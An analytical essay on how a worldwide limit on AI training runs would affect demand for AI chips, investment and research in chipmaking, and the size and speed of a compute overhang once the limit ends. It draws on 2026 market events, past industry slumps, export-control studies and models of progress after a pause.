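Chip factories are also short of capacity. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* reports that TSMC refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more production, and that its most advanced lines could meet only about a third of what customers wanted. In October the company still said demand exceeded supply.

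With a queue that long, the formula overstates the early loss. If customers want three chips for every one that TSMC can make, a limit has to remove two-thirds of demand before the company sells fewer. A ban on all R&D at the five labs would remove a quarter at most, so other buyers would take every chip the labs gave up. The true queue may be much shorter, because customers often ask for more than they need during a shortage. If demand were only 1.3 times supply, sales would start to fall once a limit removed 23% of demand, and the same ban could do that if no chips moved to other uses. Prices would fall sooner than sales volumes. Cheaper GPU rentals would reduce the income of cloud companies, and Nvidia might have to accept lower margins.

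The evidence from 2026 therefore favours the critics for the first year or two of a limit on training, though not for a halt to chip sales. The supporters have a better case over a longer period, because much of the current demand came from better models. Epoch AI attributes this year's rapid growth particularly to coding and to agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Under a limit, companies would still find new uses for existing models, and cheaper service would attract more users. But if models no longer improved much, demand would eventually grow more slowly, and nobody has a good estimate of when.

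The 2023 argument about cautious manufacturers also looks weaker now. TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, up from its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. But building so quickly makes the company more vulnerable to a sudden fall in demand, which would leave it with idle factories.

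### Lower expected sales

Chipmakers invest for demand that is years away, so they could react to a limit while their order books were still full. *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes how TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and their customers, and sends teams to the United States to check on data-centre construction and power supplies. If cloud companies cancelled buildings that would open in 2029, TSMC would learn of it early. A credible treaty might therefore affect factory plans before it took effect.

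How much TSMC cut investment in new capacity would depend on how long it expected the limit to last. TSMC takes two to three years to build a new factory and needs more time to bring it up to full output. If it expected governments to lift the limit after two years, it would have good reason to keep building, because otherwise it would be short of capacity when large training runs resumed. Under a permanent limit it would not have that reason, though it could still expect demand from inference to grow.

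Lenders and shareholders could force earlier cuts on companies that depend on outside money. Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom, warned in October that access to capital could become a bigger constraint on AI expansion than shortages of chips or memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *SOXX Heads For 7th Straight Losing Session*. The most exposed buyers include "neoclouds", younger companies that rent out AI chips and often borrow heavily to buy them. AI developers need outside money too. Anthropic is preparing a stock-market listing, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the need to work on safety. A training limit would make both companies harder to value, so they might commit to fewer chips.

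The large chipmakers have enough cash to protect their research if expectations fall. NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery?* reports that Nvidia's board added $150 billion to its share buyback programme in September, bringing the total available to $235 billion. That total is 18 times what Nvidia spent on research in the year to January 2025, so the company could cancel a small part of its buybacks and keep every chip project going. Memory makers and TSMC are also highly profitable, and they can postpone buildings and machines more easily than rebuild research teams. Lower expectations would therefore probably affect the number of chips before the quality of new designs.

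### The September 2026 sell-off

Chip shares fell in September 2026 after calls to slow AI development. On Saturday the 12th, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). On Monday the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the shares of large chip companies, closed down 5.86%, while the broader S&P 500 closed down 0.48% (정, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, 2026).

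The falls varied in a way that fits a fear of lower investment:

| Company | What it sells | Share price on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | chipmaking machines | down more than 8% |
| ASML, Applied Materials | chipmaking machines | down more than 7% |
| SK Hynix | memory | down 7.6% |
| Micron | memory | down 5.3% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | down 3.4% |

Machine makers earn most of their money when chipmakers expand, so a slowdown would threaten them more than it would threaten a company with a long queue of orders for existing products. Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which buy huge numbers of chips, rose between 1% and 2% in morning trading, apparently because investors thought these companies might save money by building less. The share prices of individual machine and memory makers come from 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news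 site. The article notes that "slowdown" could mean slower model releases, an end to growth in training runs, or direct cuts in data-centre spending, which would affect chip orders very differently.

Amodei had not proposed a training limit, so it was unclear what restriction investors were betting on. The index's movement reflects the chance of a restriction multiplied by the damage it would do, and neither can be worked out from the index alone. A fall of 6% could mean a 10% chance of a rule that destroyed 60% of chipmakers' value, or a 60% chance of one that destroyed 10%. The first rule would resemble a halt to AI chips, and the second a fairly mild limit on training.

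Other news also hurt shares that day. Oil closed above $100 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. These pressures affected the whole market, so they are a poor explanation for why chip shares fell twelve times as much. They may still have made investors quicker to sell shares in companies whose value depends on profits far in the future.

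The fall did not last. By 17 September, Intel had reached its highest price in more than two months, and AMD had risen four days in a row, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*. A fall of this size was not unusual either. The index dropped 6.3% on 1 July, according to Axios' *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled* (2026), and 11.4% in one week in October over inflation and doubts about the returns on AI spending. Even then, it was up 57% for the year, according to CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months*.

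Share prices are also a poor guide to what chipmakers build. TSMC's American-listed shares fell 15% in July (Fortune, 2026), the same month it raised its capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Analysts had expected $53.6 billion (S&P Global, 2026). A month after the September sell-off, TSMC kept that budget and said it would spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts' forecasts for its 2027 spending were still rising, to $85 billion at Goldman Sachs and $90 billion at UBS. Chief executive C.C. Wei described his planning for 2027 as prudent, but he attributed this to expensive components and a weak outlook for consumer products.

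Orders seem to have held up too. *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*, in The Business Times, cites Bank of America analysts who observed that memory prices, a good indicator of demand from data centres, had not moved. The episode gives no sign that talk alone slows investment in chips. An enforceable limit could have a very different effect, because cloud companies would have to change their plans.

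### Weaker design tools

Chip companies use AI to design chips, so a limit on training could also make their engineers less productive. But many of these tools are small and specialised. Google has used a program that learned by trial and error to arrange circuit blocks on several generations of its TPUs, and Nvidia uses a similar method to adapt its library of basic circuits to new manufacturing processes. Training such programs takes far less than 10^24 FLOP, so companies could train better ones even under MIRI's limit.

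A limit on training would affect general-purpose models more. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer code and then tests the results. It found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and Google built the change into an upcoming TPU. Engineers also use language models to write and check the code that describes a chip. Under a limit, they could keep using existing models and train them further on chip design within the limit on post-training, but they would lose the gains that larger models would have brought.

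This effect would start small, because today's tools would work as well as before, and it would grow every year. Suppose that better AI would have raised the output of all chip research by 20% a year, and that a limit stopped this completely. With other research effort held constant, price-performance in the research model is about 2.3 times lower after five years than it would have been without the limit. Halving research effort for the same five years lowers it by a factor of about 2.2. Weaker tools could therefore slow hardware progress as much as a halt to AI chip sales.

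The 20% is an assumption, though, and probably a generous one for chip research as a whole. AI can speed up writing code far more easily than making test chips, which takes months, or developing a new lithography machine. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the same assumption lowers price-performance by a factor of only about 1.5.

Chip designers also learn from new models what their next products will have to run. In September, AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion in shares for the AI company World Labs, partly to gain this kind of insight for its hardware plans. If a limit kept models from changing much, designers would learn less from them, but they could fit chips closely to existing models with less risk that a new kind of model would make the work useless. That could recover some of the speed lost to weaker tools, mostly for inference.

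## How chip innovation responded to earlier busts and trade controls

A halt to AI chip sales might cost chipmakers half of their revenue from leading-edge chips. Price-performance growth would then fall from 49% to 22% a year, but only if research spending fell in proportion to revenue and progress fell in proportion to research spending. No government has tried limiting AI training, so the best way to check these assumptions is to look at what happened when chip markets shrank for other reasons. Chipmakers have been through several deep slumps, and since October 2022 American export controls have stopped them from selling their best AI chips to China.

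### Market size and innovation

Good products attract buyers, so a simple comparison of sales and innovation can't show which caused the other. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying drugs. People of different ages take different drugs, and the American baby boom changed the number of people at each age for reasons unrelated to medical research. For each category of drug, they calculated the potential market, meaning how the market would have changed over 30 years from ageing and incomes alone. When the potential market grew by 1%, the Food and Drug Administration approved about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

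The response is less dramatic than it looks because actual sales also seem to have risen by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market. Innovation therefore grew roughly in proportion to sales, the same relationship that gives the 22% figure for chips. Acemoglu and Linn caution that the extra drugs may have been less useful than the average one, in which case medicine improved by less than the increase in the number of drugs.

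They also found that drug companies respond to market changes 10 to 20 years before they happen. An ageing population is easy to predict, while a training limit could start or end suddenly. But if chipmakers saw a limit as permanent, they would have reason to cut their longest projects first, such as new kinds of lithography.

Other estimates for drugs are lower. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* uses deaths from each disease and national income to separate demand from other influences, and finds that a 10% larger market brings 2.5% more new treatments. Earlier studies mostly put the figure near 5%. If chips responded similarly, halving the market would slow price-performance growth to about 40% a year using the 2.5% estimate, or 33% using the 5% estimate.

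Drugs are an imperfect guide, because AI chips last for years and new ones have to compete with those already in use. The same is true of PC processors. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) models the competition between Intel and AMD in that market, fitted to prices, market shares and processor speeds from 1993 to 2004. Both companies spent a fairly steady share of revenue on research, averaging 11% at Intel and 20% at AMD. In the model, both companies innovate faster when the market is larger.

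The model also has steep diminishing returns. A company with no rivals invests $1.7 billion a quarter, while a planner who maximises the benefit to society invests $6.7 billion. The planner invests about four times as much but gets only 39% more innovation, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.24. This is partly because, in the model, a company can move up at most one step in quality per quarter. Still, the result is close to the lowest drug estimate and far from a λ of 1.

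Old chips also affect the incentive to innovate. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an existing machine, so Intel had to make processors good enough to persuade people to replace ones that still worked. Goettler and Gordon estimate that Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster without AMD, because it could have charged more for each upgrade. They add that this result would reverse if first-time buyers arrived much faster, since Intel could then rely less on upgrades.

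Nvidia took about four-fifths of spending on AI chips in 2025, so its position is closer to that of Intel without AMD. Most of its sales now add to customers' computing power rather than replace old chips. If a training limit slowed that growth, Nvidia would depend more on replacement sales and would have a stronger reason to improve its chips. But the smaller market would weaken that incentive, and the model doesn't show which effect would be larger for a company without strong rivals.

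A smaller market could also slow improvements in manufacturing. As much as 90% of a new memory chip's early output can be faulty, and engineers lower the failure rate as they produce more. Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) measured this learning in seven generations of DRAM, the ordinary memory chips that manufacturers also stack to make HBM. Between 1974 and 1992, each doubling of a generation's cumulative output cut the cost per chip by about 20%.

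At that rate, a company that had made only half as many chips would pay 25% more per chip. Since HBM makes up nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost, halving the output of a new HBM generation might raise the chip's total component cost by about 16%. Most of the extra cost would disappear with the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found signs that experience carried over between generations in only two of the seven, and even there the effect was weak.

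### Slumps in chip sales

Research spending has usually fallen much less than sales:

| Slump | Change in sales | Change in research spending |
|---|---|---|
| All chipmakers, 2001 | −32% | −10% |
| All chipmakers, 2009 | about −10% | −10% |
| All chipmakers, 2019 | −12% | −1% |
| Nvidia, year to January 2020 | −7% | +19% |
| Micron, year to August 2023 | −49% | 0% |

After the dot-com boom, world chip sales dropped from $204.4 billion in 2000 to $139.0 billion in 2001, according to factbooks from the American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2021) and SIA (2023). Industry-wide research spending fell in 2001 and by another 1% in 2002, according to data from the market research firm IC Insights, reported by EDACafe (2022). The only other declines since the 1980s were in 2009 and 2019.

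Some companies kept spending on research through the 2001 collapse. TSMC raised its research budget that year even though its sales fell sharply, according to a later IC Insights review. Electronic Specifier reported that Samsung's research spending reached 25% of its chip sales, compared with 8% in 2010.

Chip companies did not protect research in the same way in 2009. They cut research spending by 10%, which must have roughly matched the fall in sales, because research took 17.5% of the industry's sales in both 2008 and 2009. Even TSMC made a small cut that year, though it raised its research budget in all the other years from 1998 to 2012. Banks were failing and credit was scarce, so companies had less chance to borrow to get through the downturn. A training limit that also frightened lenders could therefore reduce research more than the loss of orders alone would.

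Capital spending reacts to busts more strongly than research does, though with a delay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how much service American makers of chips and electronic components get from their factories, machines and other capital. That measure, available on FRED, the Federal Reserve's data site, grew 10.6% in 2001, when many machines were already on order. It grew 0.3% in 2002 and then shrank for two years.

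New process nodes still kept arriving. Intel moved to a 130-nanometre process in 2001, to 90 nanometres in 2004 and to 65 nanometres around the start of 2006. But processor speeds rose more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and lower capital spending may have been part of the reason. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Unni Pillai attributes processor progress to chipmakers' repeated purchases of better machines. If he is right, a slump could slow progress even if laboratories kept their budgets. The evidence from the 2000s can't settle this, because processors also hit heat limits in the middle of the decade.

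#### The memory downturns

Memory makers have sharper booms and busts than the rest of the industry. Memory revenue fell 33% in 2019, according to EDACafe (2020), and pulled down the industry total. Research spending hardly changed, so its share of sales rose from 13.0% to 14.6%.

The downturn of 2022 and 2023 was worse for some companies. Micron's sales fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion in a single financial year, according to its accounts. The company cut capital spending from $12.1 billion to $7.7 billion but kept research spending at $3.1 billion, which rose from a tenth of revenue to a fifth.

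High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory that matters most for AI, stayed on schedule. SK Hynix began mass production of one generation in July 2020, the next in June 2022 and a third in March 2024. However, AI was raising demand for HBM during this downturn, while PC and phone makers bought less memory. The episode suggests that memory makers can protect research through a very bad year, but it doesn't show what they would do if AI buyers left.

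#### The cryptocurrency miners

Cryptocurrency miners once bought large numbers of Nvidia's graphics cards, because chips suited to video games also suited the calculations that earned new coins. When coin prices collapsed in 2018, the miners stopped buying and sold off used cards. Nvidia's revenue fell 31% in one quarter.

In the following financial year, Nvidia's revenue fell 7% and its research spending rose 19%. Its next generation of chips came out in 2020, two years after its previous gaming chips and three years after its previous data-centre chips. In September 2022 Ethereum, the currency most of these miners worked on, switched to a system that needs no mining. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 27% in the year to January 2023, partly because pandemic demand for games had faded. Its research spending rose 39% and the H100 went on sale in the same year.

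Cryptocurrency miners resemble the AI developers that a training limit would affect, because they had one use for chips that many other people also wanted. They also sold their used graphics cards, much as developers might rent out chips they could no longer use for training. But in 2022 Nvidia could fall back on its fast-growing data-centre business, which is the business at risk today.

#### What a longer slump might do

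As a rough estimate, if chipmakers cut research in the same proportion to lost revenue as they did in 2001, a 50% loss of revenue would reduce research by about 17%. Price-performance would then grow 39% a year with a λ of 1, or 46% with a λ of 0.25, instead of the 22% expected if research also fell by 50%.

These figures are probably the most hopeful for anyone who wants chips to keep improving. Chipmakers in 2001 had good reason to expect a recovery, and sales passed their old peak in 2004. They kept research going partly to have something to sell when buyers returned. A permanent halt would remove that motive, making research more likely to shrink with the market, as it did in Acemoglu and Linn's data on drugs.

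### Export controls and American suppliers

Export controls resemble a training limit more closely than a recession does, because in both cases a government rule removes the demand. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and some chipmaking equipment to slow China's chip industry, and it tightened the rules a year later. It was already using the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies cannot supply without a licence, and had added Huawei to it in May 2019.

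Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, compared 126 American suppliers whose Chinese customers were put on a control list with similar exporters to China whose customers were not. After a listing, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, while their capital spending did not change significantly. Share prices, measured for a larger group of 156 suppliers, fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion.

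The affected suppliers didn't find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. They also stopped selling to some Chinese companies that were not on any list, probably because they feared the goods would reach listed companies. This suggests that chipmakers may not find other buyers if AI training is limited. But the suppliers came from many industries, and few had as many waiting customers as AI chipmakers have now. The financial data also end in 2022, before the AI chip controls could have had much effect.

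*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher of the Washington think tank CSIS, measured research spending, which Crosignani and colleagues did not. He sorted the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index by what managers had told investors about the controls, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each rule.

| Rule | Affected companies | Other companies |
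|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | about +30% | about +30% |
| Controls of October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

The 2022 controls covered AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the controls encouraged research, though it shows that a boom elsewhere can easily outweigh the loss of part of the Chinese market. The 2019 result is a little more informative because the AI boom had not started. But Huawei was a single customer, and chip sales rose strongly during the pandemic, so the result is weak evidence about a large and lasting loss.

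Export controls can also hurt companies beyond the banned sales. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, studies the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The companies were not mainly chipmakers, and the paper's summary doesn't cover their research.

The controls also changed what Nvidia designed. The October 2023 rules limited chips mainly by their arithmetic speed, so Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers with about 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but faster memory access. This made it useful for inference but poor for training. A training limit would push designers in a similar direction, because the permitted work would be mostly inference.

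### Innovation in China

Studies of Chinese companies disagree about whether the controls led them to do more research. The strongest evidence that they did comes from an older rule, a 2007 US restriction on exports to China of goods with military uses. Officials had proposed 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review, and *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the dropped categories as a natural comparison group. Chinese importers of the restricted goods raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41% relative to importers of the dropped goods. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many patents related to those goods.

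The dropped goods were a somewhat different kind of product, since officials chose them partly for their lower military value. More importantly, the 2007 rule covered a wide range of machinery and electronics, many of which would have been easier to copy than a leading-edge AI chip.

Results for the Entity List are mixed. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that companies on Chinese stock exchanges filed more patents and spent more on research after being put on the list. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched sanctioned companies with similar ones over nearly the same years and found no increase in research spending or in its share of revenue.

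*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared 182 sanctioned companies with others that had similar patent records. The sanctioned companies filed fewer patents, and other inventors cited them less. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors before the sanctions, which suggests that they lost knowledge as well as goods. This study deserves more weight than a simple patent count because it tests quality and identifies a cause. But it also found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply the sanctioned technologies.

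Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimated that being added to the Entity List cut a Chinese company's revenue by 58% and its employment by 33%, but did not clearly make it more likely to fail. A company that kept its research budget unchanged after losing that much revenue would spend 2.4 times as large a share of its revenue on research. Many would need state support to keep that up for long.

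### Slower progress or progress elsewhere

Chinese chips have improved but remain well behind. Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, came out three years after the H100 and needs two dies to reach about 80% of the H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, was still making advanced chips on a process similar to the 7-nanometre generation that TSMC introduced in 2018. The controls on chipmaking machines probably explain much of that gap, though China was already behind before 2022.

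Chinese developers have nonetheless found ways to use these chips. *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relies entirely on domestic chips and writes code about as well as comparable American models. In December 2025 the American government decided to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, up to half the volume sold to American customers. China attached its own conditions to protect its move towards self-reliance, keeping part of the market for domestic producers, and by late February 2026 no chips had changed hands.

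*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from CSIS, describes rising use of Chinese AI processors and a growing market share for Chinese makers of chip equipment. Some Chinese research has gone into technologies that the controls don't cover. According to Tom's Hardware's *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export bans*, Chinese researchers publish twice as much as Americans on next-generation chips. Much of that work concerns processors that imitate the structure of neurons or use light to move data. Published research may not lead to products, and none of these designs has yet replaced the GPU.

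The controls therefore seem to have slowed China's progress in the chips they targeted while moving research to Chinese suppliers and to designs the controls didn't cover. One of the main causes of that shift was that Chinese companies still wanted AI chips but had lost their best supplier, which left a large market for anyone who could make a substitute. A worldwide training limit would not create such a market, because Nvidia could still sell to everyone and buyers would have less use for the chips.

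## What happens when a training limit ends

A worldwide training limit would let companies keep buying AI chips but not use them for larger training runs. If the limit later ended, a developer could put several years' worth of extra and faster chips into a single run. Compute overhang is the amount by which developers could quickly scale up training at that point. Critics of a pause in AI development fear that this sudden growth would be more dangerous than steady growth without a pause.

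The term "hardware overhang" also has an older meaning. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses it in *Hardware overhang* for a situation where enough hardware already exists to run many copies of a powerful AI system when someone first develops the software. That meaning concerns running AI systems (inference), while most recent writers use the term when discussing training.

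### How the jump builds up

Suppose a limit takes effect when the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP, and it forbids anything larger. Chip designers keep working, so a dollar buys more computing each year. Companies keep buying chips because customers still want to use existing models. After T years the limit ends. A developer that devotes the same share of its chips to one run, for the same length of time, can now use far more than 10^26 FLOP:

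jump = (yearly growth in price-performance)^T × (yearly growth in spending)^T

One can use growth in the installed stock in place of growth in spending, as long as one measures the stock by what the chips cost. A stock measured in H100-equivalents already includes the gain from faster chips, so multiplying it by price-performance would count that gain twice.

The formula assumes that the limit starts at the size of the largest existing run. MIRI's draft treaty would set it much lower, at 10^24 FLOP. If the largest earlier run had used 10^26, developers could return to a hundred times the limit on the day it ended, even without new chips. Growth during the limit would raise that multiple further.

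### An estimate of 32,000-fold

A discussion on the forum LessWrong contains a much-inflated but instructive estimate. It appears beneath *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post written in August 2023 that defends a pause. A commenter called Logan imagined a three-year pause in large training runs and multiplied three kinds of progress:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Over three years | Running total |
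|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 4x | 64x | 64x |
| Better algorithms | 4x | 64x | 4,096x |
| More spending per run | 2x | 8x | about 32,000x |

The first row is based on the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card that Logan rated at four times the inference performance of the card before it. Logan assumed three such generations in three years, but Nvidia usually takes about two years per generation. A 4x gain every two years amounts to 8x over three years. Even 8x is too high for price-performance, which also depends on chip prices.

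The second row is wrong for a different reason. Developers could use better methods in legal runs as soon as they found them, so algorithmic gains would not pile up until the limit ended. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and counted how many required less computing than a given cap. It concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, the best legal model at the end of Logan's pause would already have most of the 64-fold gain, and lifting the limit would add only the other two factors, a jump of 512x on Logan's numbers.

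Some algorithmic gains would still come with the jump, because certain methods help only in very large training runs. A treaty that also restricted research, as MIRI's would, might prevent many of the other gains.

### The same sum with measured trends

Epoch AI's figures for recent years are much lower than Logan's. Price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year and spending on AI chips about 1.7-fold. The table applies these rates to three-year and five-year limits. Five years is the length of the pause in Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the plan would have the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

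| Case | Faster chips, 3 years | Higher spending, 3 years | Jump after 3 years | Jump after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 3.3x | 4.9x | 16x | 104x |
| Price-performance grows 22% a year | 1.8x | 4.9x | 9x | 38x |
| Price-performance stops growing | 1x | 4.9x | 5x | 14x |
| Spending stays flat, chips keep improving | 3.3x | 1x | 3.3x | 7x |

The 22% in the second row is the growth rate that the earlier research model gives when chip research falls by half. A complete stop in hardware progress would cut the three-year jump from 16x to 5x. Most of the remaining jump comes from buying more chips, which slower chip design would not affect. The reduction is larger in absolute terms over five years, from 104x to 14x.

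The five-year figures are probably too high. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. If that spending grew 1.7-fold a year, it would reach about $960 billion a year after three years and $2.8 trillion after five, which would take far more factories and electricity than are available now.

The last row has the opposite problem, because it compares one year's purchases with another's, and a developer can also train on chips it bought earlier. About two-thirds of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, so if companies repeated last year's purchases for three years, the stock would triple without any improvement in the chips, apart from losses as some old chips failed. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the commentary on MIRI's draft, says that AI chips typically last only a few years, while factories can keep making them for many years. The commentary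 therefore suggests tighter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips, in case a country joins the treaty, builds up its own chip industry and then withdraws.

These figures describe what developers could do once the limit ended. A 16-fold jump would bring them roughly to where three years of normal growth would have, and they might fall well short of that.

### Would developers catch up?

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes two simple possibilities for progress after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, so a developer that stops for two years soon catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, and the developer stays two years behind permanently. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

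One way to estimate how quickly developers would catch up after a limit ends is to ask how good a model trained in 2018 with as much computing as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, progress depends mainly on computing and developers would catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, they also need experience and better methods. Stein-Perlman expects some of both. A training run of 10^28 FLOP should go better for a team that did one of 10^27 a year earlier, and a limit would prevent that practice. Better models also speed up further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers and helping with the research, and a pause would weaken all of these effects.

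In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, computing doubles every six months, and the speed of research grows with the square root of the computing devoted to it.

If a developer in this model pauses for 12 months at the start, its computing quadruples, and its research then runs twice as fast as it would have at the outset. Solving Gan's equations gives an end to the period after about 23 months, only about five months later than without the pause.

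The same equations can separate the effect of faster chips from the effect of buying more of them. If computing did not grow at all during the pause, the delay would be the full 12 months. If companies kept buying more chips but price-performance stopped improving, the delay would be about seven months, assuming price-performance would otherwise have improved at Epoch AI's rate. A year's freeze in chip progress would therefore add less than two months to the delay. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, and the model leaves out the experience that teams gain from intermediate runs, so the real delay would probably be longer.

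Faster progress after a pause does not necessarily increase overall risk. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer spends less time operating dangerous models during the period. But Gan assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly risk from training stronger models. If faster progress adds more risk than that, as critics of a pause worry, a pause could raise the probability of catastrophe instead.

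After waiting a year, a developer could also choose to follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. Competition would make that choice difficult unless a rule held all developers to it.

#### How long the jump would take

The LessWrong post argues that an overhang does more harm than good only if developers use it up very quickly. Suppose that without a pause, the world would have had two years to study increasingly powerful models before superintelligence. If developers took two years to use up the overhang, none of that time would be lost. The loss would be serious only if they used it up within months, or a year at most. According to the post, this is unlikely because a pause would weaken every input to AI at once, and some inputs take time to rebuild however much money is available.

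Another commenter replied that this holds for a pause in all AI research but not for a limit on the largest runs, which governments are more likely to adopt. Under such a limit, chips and algorithms would improve almost as fast as before. The 2026 evidence on chip demand supports that reply for the first year or two.

Still, the chips would be in use for other work when the limit ended. If demand for inference still exceeded supply, as it did in 2026, a company that moved chips from customers to training would lose revenue. It might prefer to set aside newly delivered chips, but collecting enough for a very large cluster could take several months. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the training run would take weeks or months more. A 16x jump could plausibly happen within a year, but hardly within a few weeks.

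### Evidence from other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for earlier cases in which an outside event held a technology back while its main input kept improving. He searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. The graphs came from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies.

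The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers stopped setting records in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until the late 1950s. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend before another pause. Heninger adds that few people had much money to spend on record-breaking cars, so someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the technology had been important.

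The data for optical cables look even more like an overhang, with a pause followed by a full return to trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because engineers had to make three design changes at once to reach the next generation, where earlier generations had needed only one.

A reader suggested warships as a possible example of an overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and aircraft improved greatly while it was in force. After it ended in 1936, the United States built carriers at an extraordinary rate. Heninger checked figures for total naval tonnage and found something like an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for other great powers. He concluded that the figures were too unreliable to use. World War II is also a simpler explanation for the American shipbuilding than the end of the treaty.

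Heninger thinks the overhangs did not appear because governments rarely lift restrictions completely, bans drive away investors and talent, and suppliers invest less when they lose a large customer. He expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, if it resumes at all, but still considers an overhang plausible enough to worry about.

A commenter on Heninger's article replied that AI may differ from most technologies, which advance through research on the technology itself and so make no progress when that research stops. AI may depend mainly on computing, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reply to Heninger's point about inputs, at least where a limit covers only training. Jet engines improved without help from racing drivers because air forces and airlines wanted them, and AI chips could likewise improve because companies wanted them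 for inference.

AI's recent history also gives the reply some support. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the current boom drew on an existing overhang. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and factories could easily switch to AI designs. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 1,000 since the start of 2022. This growth shows that the chip industry can meet sudden demand for AI on a very large scale, although it was not a recovery from a limit, since no government had held AI back before 2022.

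### Would the end be sudden?

An overhang does little harm if the limit never ends and nobody evades it. Stein-Perlman listed several ways a limit could end abruptly. It could expire without renewal, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after seeing a foreign rival pull ahead. He considered a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

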